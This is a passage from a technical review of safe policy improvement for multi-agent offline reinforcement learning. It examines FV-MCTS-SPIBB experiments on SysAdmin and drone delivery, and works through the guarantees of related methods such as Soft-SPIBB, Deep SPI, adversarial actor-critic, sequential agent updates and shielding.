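| Machines | MCTS-SPIBB | FV-MCTS-SPIBB with variable elimination | FV-MCTS-SPIBB with Max-Plus |
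|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | beats the baseline | best of the three | slightly behind variable elimination |
| 8 | 13.4 | about 22 | 22.3 |
| 16 | beats the baseline | too slow | beats MCTS-SPIBB |
| 24 | stops working | too slow | beats the baseline |
| 32 | stops working | too slow | beats the baseline |

With 8 machines, the baseline earns about 12. The standard deviation of the return is 2.8 for FV-MCTS-SPIBB and 2.7 for MCTS-SPIBB, so with 100 runs the standard error of each mean is about 0.3. A difference of 9 points is far too large to be due to chance.

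The two factored versions maximise the same kind of payoffs, but only variable elimination is guaranteed to find the maximum on a ring. Their similar scores with 4 and 8 machines suggest that Max-Plus loses little from the cycle in the graph. If the payoffs are wrong, for example because they give too much weight to an agent's own rewards, both versions have the same error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

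On a ring of 3 machines, SPIBB, MCTS-SPIBB and FV-MCTS-SPIBB performed about equally well. For larger rings, nobody knows how close FV-MCTS-SPIBB comes to the best policy in Π0. A comparison with the exact SPIBB solution could show this, but SPIBB stops working at 4 machines.

In a 2025 workshop paper, Bianchi and colleagues reported the same comparison with 10,000 simulations for MCTS-SPIBB, ten times as many as before. They also added SDP-SPIBB, which uses exact updates and has no simulation error. With 8 machines, MCTS-SPIBB and SDP-SPIBB both scored around 15, the baseline about 13 and FV-MCTS-SPIBB about 22.

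The 2024 paper described 1,000 simulations as enough for MCTS-SPIBB to converge. The algorithm's lead over the baseline grew from about 1.4 to 2 points in the workshop paper, but the baseline's score also changed by a point, so the extra simulations may not have caused the increase.

SDP-SPIBB gained only about 2 points over the baseline, while FV-MCTS-SPIBB gained 9 with an approximate search. A better search therefore wouldn't close the gap, which probably exists because SDP-SPIBB counts whole joint states and joint actions. This inference assumes that the methods used comparable count thresholds, which neither paper states.

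### The same planner with and without the constraint

Bianchi and colleagues also ran the planner without the SPI constraint to see what the constraint contributes. This version, FV-MCTS-Max-Plus, searches the same estimated model but may choose any joint action, however rarely its components appear in the log. The table shows the mean returns they report.

| Network | Trajectories | Baseline | Without the constraint | FV-MCTS-SPIBB |
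|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 8 | 5 | about 12 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Ring of 8 | 50,000 | about 12 | about 22 | about 22 |
| Star of 16 | 5 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| Star of 16 | 100 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| Star of 16 | 10,000 | 21.2 | 38.9 | 37.1 |

With 5 trajectories, the unconstrained planner performs about 9% worse than the baseline in both networks. If each trajectory has 20 steps, the log contains 100 transitions. A machine in the ring has 162 components, so at least 62 have no observations. The size of the loss may therefore depend on the default the programmers chose for components without data.

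FV-MCTS-SPIBB's small gains with 5 trajectories are less certain. In the star, the baseline's mean is 21.2 and the average of its worst 15% of runs is 19.4. If returns are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 1.2, and the gain of 0.3 is slightly less than two standard errors. In the ring, the gain is about 1 if the baseline earns 12, but almost nothing if it earns 13, as in the workshop paper. These results are consistent with safety, but the planner may have copied the baseline most of the time.

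The result for the star with 100 trajectories is better evidence for the constraint. FV-MCTS-SPIBB earned 1.8 more than the baseline there, so it must have changed the policy, and it also outperformed the unconstrained planner.

With 10,000 trajectories, the constrained planner, FV-MCTS-SPIBB, improves on the baseline's return by 15.9, about a tenth less than the unconstrained planner's improvement of 17.7. The unconstrained planner's returns vary more, but its worst 15% of runs still average almost 36, compared with 19.4 for the baseline. The test therefore shows no harm that the constraint could have prevented with this much data.

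### Delivery drones

The second simulator is Multi-UAV Delivery, which Choudhury and colleagues introduced. Each drone starts in a random grid cell and has to reach a circular target region and board there. Its ten actions include moving, staying in place and boarding. Boarding earns a reward of 1,000, and being close to the target earns smaller rewards. Drones lose reward for moving away from their targets, colliding, or boarding in the same region at the same time as another drone.

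The coordination graph links drones that share a target or might collide. It therefore changes as they fly and may contain several cycles, so Max-Plus is not guaranteed to converge. Sixteen drones have 10¹⁶ joint actions.

In the scaling test, Bianchi and colleagues averaged over 50 runs of 50 steps each and raised the number of simulations per decision to 1,000. FV-MCTS-SPIBB was the only safe policy improvement method that could handle the problem.

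| Drones | Baseline | FV-MCTS-SPIBB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 457.7 | 655.6 | 43% |
| 16 | 454.2 | 748.1 | 65% |

The baseline's return hardly changes when the number of drones doubles, which suggests that these figures are averages per drone. In SysAdmin, the baseline's return is higher in the larger network.

The safety test used 8 drones, datasets of 50 to 20,000 trajectories, and a smaller search with 100 simulations and a depth of 10 steps. With 50 trajectories, the unconstrained planner scored below the baseline, while Bianchi and colleagues describe FV-MCTS-SPIBB as similar to the baseline. They give the figures 372.1 and 412.1 but don't make it entirely clear what each refers to. The first is probably the unconstrained planner's return, and the second could be that of FV-MCTS-SPIBB or the baseline.

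Whether 412.1 is FV-MCTS-SPIBB's return or the baseline's matters for the safety claim. If it is FV-MCTS-SPIBB's and the baseline earned 457.7, as in the scaling test, the new policy is 10% worse than the baseline. If it is the baseline's, the baseline's score dropped by 10% between two tests with the same number of drones. Either difference needs an error estimate before anyone can interpret it.

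With 5,000 trajectories, the unconstrained planner still performed worse than the baseline, both on average and in its worst 15% of runs, while FV-MCTS-SPIBB outperformed the baseline. Ignoring the constraint can therefore hurt performance even with far more data than the 5 trajectories in SysAdmin. The two planners' average returns converged as the datasets grew further.

### What the 100 runs measure

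In their conference slides, Bianchi and colleagues present the safety results as showing that FV-MCTS-SPIBB preserves SPIBB's guarantees. Testing that claim requires computing a new policy from each of many datasets, as Laroche and colleagues did in their 100,000 gridworld repetitions.

For SysAdmin, Bianchi and colleagues describe 100 runs per dataset size but don't state whether they collected a new dataset for each run. In the comparison with MCTS-SPIBB on 8 machines, they say both methods used the same dataset, so there may have been only one dataset per size.

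Suppose the baseline earns 12, and an algorithm returns a policy that earns 14 when given nineteen datasets out of twenty, but one that earns 6 when given the twentieth. An experimenter who draws a single dataset has a 95% chance of getting a policy that earns 14. Running that policy 100 times gives a more precise estimate of the 14 but no information about the bad datasets.

Drawing a new dataset for every run would include the bad datasets, but one run per dataset is too noisy to show which ones are bad. With a standard deviation of 2.8, a policy that earns 14 on average earns less than 12 in about a quarter of its runs.

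Bianchi and colleagues also report the 15% CVaR, calculated over runs. This is about 8.1 for the hypothetical algorithm, assuming a new dataset in every run and normally distributed returns, and about 7.6 for the baseline. The algorithm therefore looks safer by this measure, although one dataset in twenty leads to a policy that earns half as much as the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues use the same name for a different measurement. They compute each policy's performance and then average over the worst policies, so bad luck during a run doesn't hide a bad dataset.

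A useful test could use 59 independent datasets rather than 100,000. If an algorithm returns no policy worse than the baseline on any of the 59, its failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Each policy would also need enough runs to tell a real loss from noise. The safety tests on the ring, the star and the drones cover twelve combinations of problem and dataset size. Even if each combination used a separate dataset and none produced a failure, the same calculation would only show that the failure rate is below 22%, and it would treat the three problems as one.

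### The missing thresholds

Readers also can't calculate the theorem's guarantee for these experiments, because the 2024 paper gives no values for the thresholds m_k, for δ or for ζ. The documentation for the earlier MCTS-SPIBB code, by Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, doesn't list the thresholds either, though it describes scripts that save each dataset and a table of the pairs that pass the threshold.

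The results give a rough upper limit on the threshold m_k. The policy can change in a joint state only if at least one agent has two local actions that pass the threshold in the same local situation. In the 100 transitions from 5 trajectories on the ring, two actions can't both appear more than 50 times. So if the gain with that log is real, m_k was at most 50, or at most 400 if the eight machines share their counts. The formula requires an m_k of about 340 million for a slack of a tenth of the maximum return.

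The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the error term in ζ even when m_k is unknown. The next table covers the most favourable case, in which all observations of a machine come from one local situation and are split equally between its two actions. As before, there are 8 factors, each trajectory has 20 steps, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

| Trajectories | Most observations per local action | Smallest possible error term in ζ |
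|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 259 V_max |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 18 V_max |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5.8 V_max |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 2.6 V_max |

The gain over the baseline reduces ζ, but the bound is still vacuous even with the largest dataset. FV-MCTS-SPIBB's return rose from about 12 to 22.3. V_max is at least as large as any return a policy achieves, so this gain is at most 46% of V_max, and ζ stays above 2 V_max.

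Sharing counts between the eight machines would reduce the error term, but real logs spread their observations over many local situations. If the largest dataset covers all 162 components equally, the error term is still about 8 V_max with shared counts. The theorem may hold for these experiments, but it can't explain why the policies were safe.

The error term is undefined for the drone domain, because it divides by 1 − γ and Bianchi and colleagues set γ = 1 there. A proof for runs of fixed length could presumably replace 1/(1 − γ) with a number of steps, but Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover that case.

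### Conditions missing from the tests

All the baselines leave a lot of room for improvement. In the star, for example, the unconstrained planner raised the return from 21.2 to 38.9. With such a weak baseline, a planner can make many mistakes and still improve on it. A baseline close to the optimum would be a harder safety test, because most changes to it would be harmful. Laroche and colleagues included such baselines in their tests on random MDPs.

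Bianchi and colleagues varied the size of the dataset for 8 and 16 machines and for 8 drones. They ran 24 and 32 machines only in the scaling test, so there is no evidence about how FV-MCTS-SPIBB behaves with that many machines when data are scarce.

The experimenters supplied the dependency labels from their own knowledge of the domain, so the experiments don't show how much a missing dependency or a shared power supply would reduce return. One could test this in SysAdmin with little extra work by leaving one neighbour out of the labels or by making two machines fail together.

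It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from coordination, because the comparisons include no version in which each agent chooses its action without considering its neighbours' actions. In SysAdmin, an agent mostly affects its own machine, so such a version might achieve much of the gain.

Bianchi and colleagues chose the search settings by measuring performance on SysAdmin with 8 machines and 5,000 trajectories. They ran only five experiments per setting. With a standard deviation of 2.8, the standard error of each average is about 1.3, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of one or two points. The main text gives the best exploration constant as the number of agents, but the appendix gives it as the number of agents plus 2.

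Performance was good with 100 simulations and increased only a little with 1,000. This gives some reassurance that such a short search is enough, at least on a ring of 8 machines, but a search can also level off at the wrong answer if its payoffs are biased.

The published follow-ups appear to come from the same group. The experiments in the workshop paper again stop at 32 machines. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, the journal article by Bianchi and colleagues, evaluates MCTS-SPIBB and SDP-SPIBB on four benchmark domains instead of testing the factored planner further. Other work on offline learning for teams is hard to compare with these results. For example, Zamboni and colleagues used a different decision problem and didn't require the new policy to match the baseline.

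## Weaker guarantees for larger problems

The SPIBB theorem requires far more data than any team will have, yet copying the baseline where data are scarce seems to work. Several researchers have therefore changed what the theorem guarantees or what it measures. Some replace the count threshold with an error budget, others use prediction errors or a family of value functions, and others improve one agent at a time. Many of these methods were developed for single agents, so one has to work out from the formulas what happens to their guarantees in a team.

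### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB may remove an action with 20 observations completely but may not touch one with 19. Soft-SPIBB, the algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, gives each state a budget b and charges every change in probability against it:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_0(a\mid s)\big| \le b$$

The error bound e(s, a) is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the count of the pair (s, a). The table shows this for the earlier four-action example, with e = 1/√N and b = 0.1.

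| Action | Count | Q in the estimated model | Baseline | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 32 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| a₃ | 24 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| a₄ | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

The fast version of the algorithm moves probability from the action with the lowest Q to the one with the largest gain per unit of error. Moving all of a₁'s probability to a₄ uses 0.1 × (0.354 + 0.25) = 0.06 of the allowed error. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move another 0.09 from a₂ to a₄. The average Q rises to 3.1, slightly above SPIBB's 3.0, but this relies on a₄'s 16 observations, which are too few to meet SPIBB's threshold.

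The paper's first theorem covers a policy that respects the budget and has a non-negative average advantage over the baseline in every state of the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy loses at most bV_max/(1 − γ), where

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_D(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

This theorem avoids the factor 2^|S| because it requires only the baseline's return after each action, a single number, rather than the whole distribution over next states. The logarithm therefore grows linearly with the number of agents. In SysAdmin with 8 machines, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a slack of a tenth of V_max, moving all probability from one joint action to another requires about 2.1 million observations of each, compared with 16 million for the two-successor version of SPIBB.

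The data needed is proportional to the square of the probability moved, so moving 10% takes about 21,000 observations of each action. But if returns are never negative, moving 1% in every state can't lose more than a tenth of V_max, even without any data. Moving more than 1% requires over 214 observations of each of the two actions. In the best-covered joint state of the largest SysAdmin log, each joint action has about 195 observations if the agents choose at random. An action with no observations has an infinite error bound, so Soft-SPIBB still needs two observed joint actions in the same joint state before it can change anything.

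This theorem covers the result of a single improvement step. For a policy computed with repeated steps, the paper has a second theorem, which requires a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every pair,

$$\sum_{s',a'} e(s',a')\,\pi_0(a'\mid s')\,T(s'\mid s,a) \le \kappa\, e(s,a)$$

Here e is the larger error bound that includes 2^|S|. The condition requires that following the baseline for one step does not lead, on average, to pairs with far fewer observations. With γ = 0.9, the error may grow by at most 11% on average. Suppose all trajectories start in one joint state and then divide evenly between two others that occur only at that step. Each pair there has half as many observations, so its error is 41% larger and the condition fails. The trajectories in a team's log branch into far more than two joint states, and a single unobserved pair that the baseline might reach makes the left side infinite.

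Scholl and colleagues concluded that the original algorithms are not provably safe, and they proposed variants that enforce the advantage condition. Even where the second theorem applies, its guarantee is weak. Its budget term is (1 + γ)bV_max/((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)), which is 1,900 bV_max for γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, compared with 10 bV_max in the first theorem. The guarantee also subtracts a term for how differently the baseline visits states in the true and estimated models.

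Computation is no easier than before. The fast version's improvement step takes on the order of |S||A|² operations, which with 24 machines is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for each joint state.

### Estimating a baseline that nobody wrote down

Soft-SPIBB and SPIBB both need the baseline's action probabilities. If people made the decisions, the log records what they did but not how likely they were to do it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* uses the observed frequencies N_D(s, a)/N_D(s) instead, and a uniform distribution in states that the log doesn't contain. Its theorem takes any algorithm with slack ζ and failure probability δ and gives a guarantee against the true baseline with failure probability δ + 2δ′ and slack

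$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

where R_max bounds the reward and N is the number of trajectories. The term |S||A| comes from a union bound over all sets of state-action pairs. It is outside the logarithm, so the exponential growth that Wienhöft and colleagues removed from the transition estimates returns here. The table shows how many trajectories keep the added slack to a tenth of R_max/(1 − γ), with δ′ = 0.05.

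| SysAdmin machines | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 million |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹² |
| 32 | 8.9 × 10⁴² |

Part of the proof is also informal. It treats the estimated baseline as the policy that collected the data, on the grounds that the data are more likely under the estimate than under the true baseline. It then relies on an argument that the correlation between the estimate and the data can only reduce the error.

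The paper reports little loss of performance compared with using the true baseline, but defaulting to uniformly random actions in unseen states matters much more in a team. With 8 machines there are 43 million joint states, and a log of a million transitions contains at most a million of them. In the other 97.7%, an algorithm that "copies the baseline" would choose uniformly among 256 joint actions. If people chose their actions carefully, this could be far worse than what they did.

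Estimating each agent's local policy separately would need much less data, but it is accurate only if the agents choose independently. Suppose a controller tosses a coin and plays either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each agent takes each action half the time, so multiplying the separate estimates gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability 1/4 each. If those combinations make two drones collide, the drones would collide half the time under the estimated baseline but never under the true one. FV-MCTS-SPIBB avoids this problem when the baseline is a program, because it only needs to sample joint actions from the program.

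### Counting similar states

In a continuous problem no state occurs twice, so exact counts are all 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues' SPIBB-DQN replaces them with pseudo-counts. The pseudo-count for a state and action is the sum of the similarities between that state and each recorded state where the baseline took the same action. Similarity is 1 for identical states and falls to 0 at a chosen distance.

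DQN stands for deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts Q. For a recorded reward r and next state s′, SPIBB-DQN trains the network towards

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in B}\pi_0(a'\mid s')Q(s',a') + \Big(\sum_{a'\notin B}\pi_0(a'\mid s')\Big)\max_{a'\notin B}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where B contains the actions whose pseudo-counts are below the threshold. This is SPIBB's improvement step applied to individual transitions.

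The method has no safety proof because SPIBB's concentration bound needs repeated samples from one distribution, and neighbouring states can have different distributions, for example on either side of a wall. The network's predictions also have errors that the count does not measure. According to the estimated-baseline paper, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB with neural networks were more reliable and had better average returns than ordinary deep Q-learning in experiments on a continuous navigation task.

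Pseudo-counts alone don't solve the problem of many agents. Suppose similarity reaches 0 at a distance of 0.2. Two states that differ by 0.05 in one coordinate have a similarity of 0.75. If 16 drones each differ by 0.05 in one coordinate, the Euclidean distance is 0.05 × √16 = 0.2 and the similarity is 0. The pseudo-count also includes only records with the same joint action. The obvious remedy would be a separate pseudo-count for each factor, using only the relevant neighbours, but this would still lack a proof.

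### Small steps in a learned model

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves an improvement theorem for neural networks, but for online learning, where the agent collects new data after every update. An encoder maps each observation to a compact latent state, and a world model predicts rewards and next latent states from it. The theorem uses the world model's average prediction errors on the states and actions that the current policy visits, instead of counts.

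Averages are normally too weak for a safety guarantee, because a new policy may go where the errors are large. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by limiting the ratio between the new and old probability of every action. Write c for the largest such ratio. Then

$$\rho(\pi_I, M^*) - \rho(\pi_0, M^*) \ \ge\ \rho(\pi_I, \bar M) - \rho(\pi_0, \bar M) - E$$

$$E = H\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/c-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

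M̄ is the world model, H is the average episode length under the old policy, and L_R and L_P are the average errors in rewards and transitions. K_V limits how fast the predicted value can change between nearby latent states. The theorem also requires episodes that are certain to end, an encoder that stays fixed during the update, and γ > 1/2.

The ratio c must be below 1/γ for the errors to add up to a finite total, because each step into the future can multiply an error's weight by up to c, while discounting multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, c must be below about 1.11, and with γ = 0.99, below about 1.01.

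For a team, c is the ratio between probabilities of joint actions. If agents choose independently and all of them change their policies, their ratios multiply, so each agent gets only a small part of the allowance. The next table uses γ = 0.9.

| Agents that change together | Limit on each agent's ratio | Limit for an action with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 | 0.556 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 0.507 |
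| 32 | 1.003 | 0.502 |

The permitted policies have ratios between 2 − C and C. With C = 1.05 and a single agent, lowering an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 takes 77 updates, each with fresh data. An online learner can make up for small steps by taking many of them, but an operator with one log can take only the first. If the old policy never takes an action, that action's probability stays at zero, so a deterministic baseline can't change at all.

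For discrete latent states, Delgrange and colleagues also give a version with a confidence level. The sample size in its proof doesn't depend directly on the number of states or actions, which could help with large teams. But the method estimates L_P as one minus the average probability the model assigned to the observed next state, which overestimates the error whenever the environment is random.

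Suppose each machine has two possible next conditions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A perfect model gives the actual outcome an average probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for one machine, and 0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20 for eight machines together. The estimated error is then 0.80, although the true error is zero. With 20-step episodes, γ = 0.9 and c = 1.05, the error term exceeds 900 V_max if the latent state includes every machine's condition.

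The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that removes the incentive to change action probabilities too much in one update. DeepSPI subtracts the world model's prediction errors from each action's advantage before applying the same limit. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and a strict limit on the ratio of new to old action probabilities. DeepSPI updates the encoder together with the policy and only discourages large ratios, so the theorem doesn't quite cover the algorithm used in the experiments.

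Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games with added randomness, using 8 runs per game. It had better aggregate scores than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar world model without restricting how the encoder changes the policy. DeepSPI's transition error was 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22, while their reward errors didn't differ significantly. A run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

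The DreamSPI variant is closer to offline SPI because it improves the policy on trajectories simulated in the world model. It learned in several Atari games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. These games have one player and few actions. Aggregate scores also don't show how often an update made the policy worse.

### Pessimism relative to the baseline

Another way to avoid counts is to consider every value function that is consistent with the log and to choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline. This resembles the robust baseline regret of Petrik and colleagues, with value functions in place of MDPs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In simplified form, the method solves

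$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f \in F_\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big]$$

F_π is the set of functions that fit the log as value functions of π. The bracket compares the average value of π's actions with the value of the recorded action. The actual algorithm replaces this strict set with a penalty on functions that fit the log badly.

The safety argument starts as it does for robust baseline regret. The baseline is a candidate with a margin of zero, so the maximum is never negative. If F_π contains π's true value function, the minimum can't exceed the true difference. That difference, averaged over the baseline's discounted visits, equals (1 − γ) times π's true improvement over the baseline. The chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, apart from errors due to finite data and imperfect optimisation. This holds for any weight on the penalty, whereas SPIBB's result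 depends on its threshold.

The finite-data error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. With 8 machines and ten possible values per entry, this logarithm is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a full table and about 3,000 for a sum of 8 local functions with 162 entries each. But the argument requires the true value function to be among the candidates, and a team's value function usually isn't a sum of local terms. A neural network can represent more functions, but it is hard to check that it represents the right one. The method must also choose a joint action, and training two networks against each other may not find the solution that the proof assumes.

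Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) extend the idea in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a set of learned models instead of value functions. The same argument applies even when the reference policy did not collect the log. Their guarantee requires a model class that contains the true system, which for a team again means knowing its structure.

### Improving one agent at a time

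A team can do worse when all its agents improve their policies separately and simultaneously. Suppose two agents receive a shared reward of 4 if both play action 0, 5 if exactly one switches to action 1, and 0 if both switch. From (0, 0), each agent would raise the reward by switching alone, but if both switch, the reward falls to 0. Updating the agents in sequence avoids this, because the second agent keeps action 0 once the first has switched.

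Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2022) turn this into a learning method in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Let Q(s, a₁, …, aᵢ) be the expected return when the first i agents take the given actions and the others follow the current policy. The advantage of a joint action over the current policy is then

$$A(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Q(s,a_1,\ldots,a_i) - Q(s,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1})\big]$$

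where the term subtracted for i = 1 is V(s), the value of the current policy. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the identity is exact, even if the value function doesn't split over a coordination graph. If each agent in turn chooses a policy that makes its own term non-negative on average, given the agents before it, the team's advantage is non-negative too. A penalty on large changes covers the fact that the new policy visits different states. With exact values, the team's return never falls from one round to the next.

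Each round compares only local actions, 64 in total for 32 machines. But the last agent has to evaluate its actions under the other 31 agents' new policies, using data collected under their old ones. The method corrects for this by weighting each transition by the product of 31 probability ratios. If every agent raises the probability of one action from 0.5 to 0.658, as in the earlier importance-sampling example, the average squared weight is about 1.1³¹ ≈ 19. A million transitions are then about as informative as 52,000 collected under the new policies. This reduction is far smaller than when the ratios multiply over whole trajectories.

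The bigger weakness is where the sequence can stop. Consider a different game with these payoffs.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0 | 8 |

Under the baseline, each agent independently plays 0 with probability 0.9, so the team's average payoff is 4.13. Agent 1's expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if it plays 0 and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 if it plays 1, so it moves to 0. Agent 2 does the same, and the team settles at (0, 0) with a payoff of 5. Neither agent can improve on this alone, although (1, 1) has a payoff of 8.

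The advantage of (1, 1) is 8 − 4.13 = 3.87, made up of −3.33 for agent 1 and +7.2 for agent 2. The sequential method rejects agent 1's change because its term is negative, before considering the gain from agent 2's. A log of 10,000 rounds contains about 100 examples of (1, 1), so ordinary SPIBB with a threshold of 20 would find it. The sequential method's guarantee still holds, because 5 is more than 4.13, but the method misses the larger improvement, which requires both agents to change together.

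An agent in this game prefers action 1 only if the other agent plays it with probability above 5/13, or about 0.38. Suppose a larger team earns 8 if everyone plays 1, 5 if everyone plays 0, and nothing otherwise. An agent then prefers action 1 only if each of the others plays it with probability above 0.483 in a team of 8, or above 0.496 in a team of 32. So in a large team, a baseline that slightly favours action 0 keeps everyone on that worse convention.

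*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an offline version. It updates agents in sequence using only actions from the log, and it rewards randomness so that agents keep trying actions the baseline rarely took. In the two-agent game, enough randomness would lift both agents above 0.38 and let them reach (1, 1). The method's guarantees differ from the SPI criterion. The paper proves that the modified objective improves steadily and that the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where agents favour better actions but still sometimes take worse ones.

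### Agents that see only part of the state

The methods so far assume that someone sees the whole joint state while the team is running. In Zamboni and colleagues' SCAM-FQI, each agent sees only its own state and the states of the agents that share information with it. The algorithm builds on fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a regression to the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent runs its own regression and maximises over its own actions.

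The theorem bounds the gap to the optimal team policy. With n agents, K iterations and probability at least 1 − δ, the printed bound is

$$V^\star - V^{\pi_K} \le \frac{2\gamma^{K-1}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\gamma V_{max} + \sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_r + \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_P\Big) + \frac{2n}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{22\,C\,V_{max}^2\ln(|F|Kn/\delta)}{|D_i|}} + \sqrt{20\,\epsilon_{INH}}\right)$$

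ε_r and ε_P measure how badly each agent's local information predicts its rewards and the transitions, summed over agents. |F| is the number of functions the regression can choose from, |D_i| is the size of one agent's dataset, and ε_INH is the error that remains even with the best function. C is the coverage constant for all policies, and it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

As printed, the terms for unshared information shrink to zero as K grows, because γ^(K−1) multiplies them. That can't be right in general. If an agent's reward depends on something it never sees, repeating the regression won't reveal it. The recursion in the proof adds these errors again at every iteration, so they should build up to

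$$\frac{2\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\epsilon_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\epsilon_P\Big)$$

With γ = 0.9 and K = 50, the printed factor in front of √C ε_r is about 0.11, while the corrected factor is 200.

A separate result bounds the extra regression error from leaving out some agents' states by the conditional mutual information between those states and the regression target, given the states the agent does see. If a distant machine's state adds no information about the agent's future rewards, leaving it out does not increase the error. Sharing fewer states also makes the regression simpler.

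The guarantee doesn't compare the new policy with a baseline, so a policy can satisfy it and still be worse than the one already in use. The second failure of coordination, where both agents switch at once, can also occur. In the game that pays 4 if both agents play 0, 5 if only one switches to 1, and 0 if both switch, consider a baseline where each agent plays 0 with probability 0.9. The average team payoff in the log is then 4.1 when an agent plays 0 and 4.5 when it plays 1. Both agents therefore choose 1, and the payoff falls from the baseline's 4.14 to 0. The bound allows for this through ε_r, since an agent's own action doesn't determine its reward.

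In Zamboni and colleagues' simulated factory, each of the 20 production cells decides where to send its products, and its reward is the negative of the time until a product returns to it or is finished. The cells shared either their full states or just whether they were busy. Sharing only the busy signal led to faster convergence without harming overall performance. Each setting was run with five random seeds. The logged data came from uniformly random policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about improving on a good baseline.

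### Adding a shield

These guarantees all concern average return, while the shield of Galesloot and colleagues removes actions that are too risky. The researchers judge the risk from the log by giving each transition probability an interval based on its count, so that the true MDP lies within all the intervals with probability at least 1 − δ_I. The shield permits an action if its worst-case chance of reaching a target safely is above 1 − θ, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.

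The assumption about later choices limits the shield's guarantee. Suppose θ = 0.2 and an action has a 10% chance of leading to an unsafe state, after which the agent could continue without risk. The shield does not account for past risk, so it permits the action every time. An agent that takes it ten times in a row has a 65% chance of entering an unsafe state.

The shield also changes the baseline by removing forbidden actions and spreading their probability equally over the permitted ones. The SPI part of the guarantee compares the new policy with this shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original. SPIBB's proof also requires the baseline to have collected the data, which the shielded baseline did not, so the improvement guarantee seems to need an extra argument.

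The experiments used four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each. Shielding helped most with small datasets. The largest benchmark was a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states and four actions, or roughly 470,000 state-action pairs. There, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Shielding has therefore worked on a table several times larger than those that stopped SPIBB in the SysAdmin tests, but only with one controlled agent.

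With 8 machines, the intervals would be nearly useless. If each machine has three possible next conditions, there are about 7 × 10¹³ transitions to cover. With δ_I = 0.1, the interval around a probability estimated from 20 observations then extends 0.93 in each direction. Hardly any action would pass the worst-case test, and the theorem assumes that at least one passes in every state. When none does, the implementation permits the action that comes closest to passing and any others within a small margin of it. This may be sensible, but the theorem no longer covers it.
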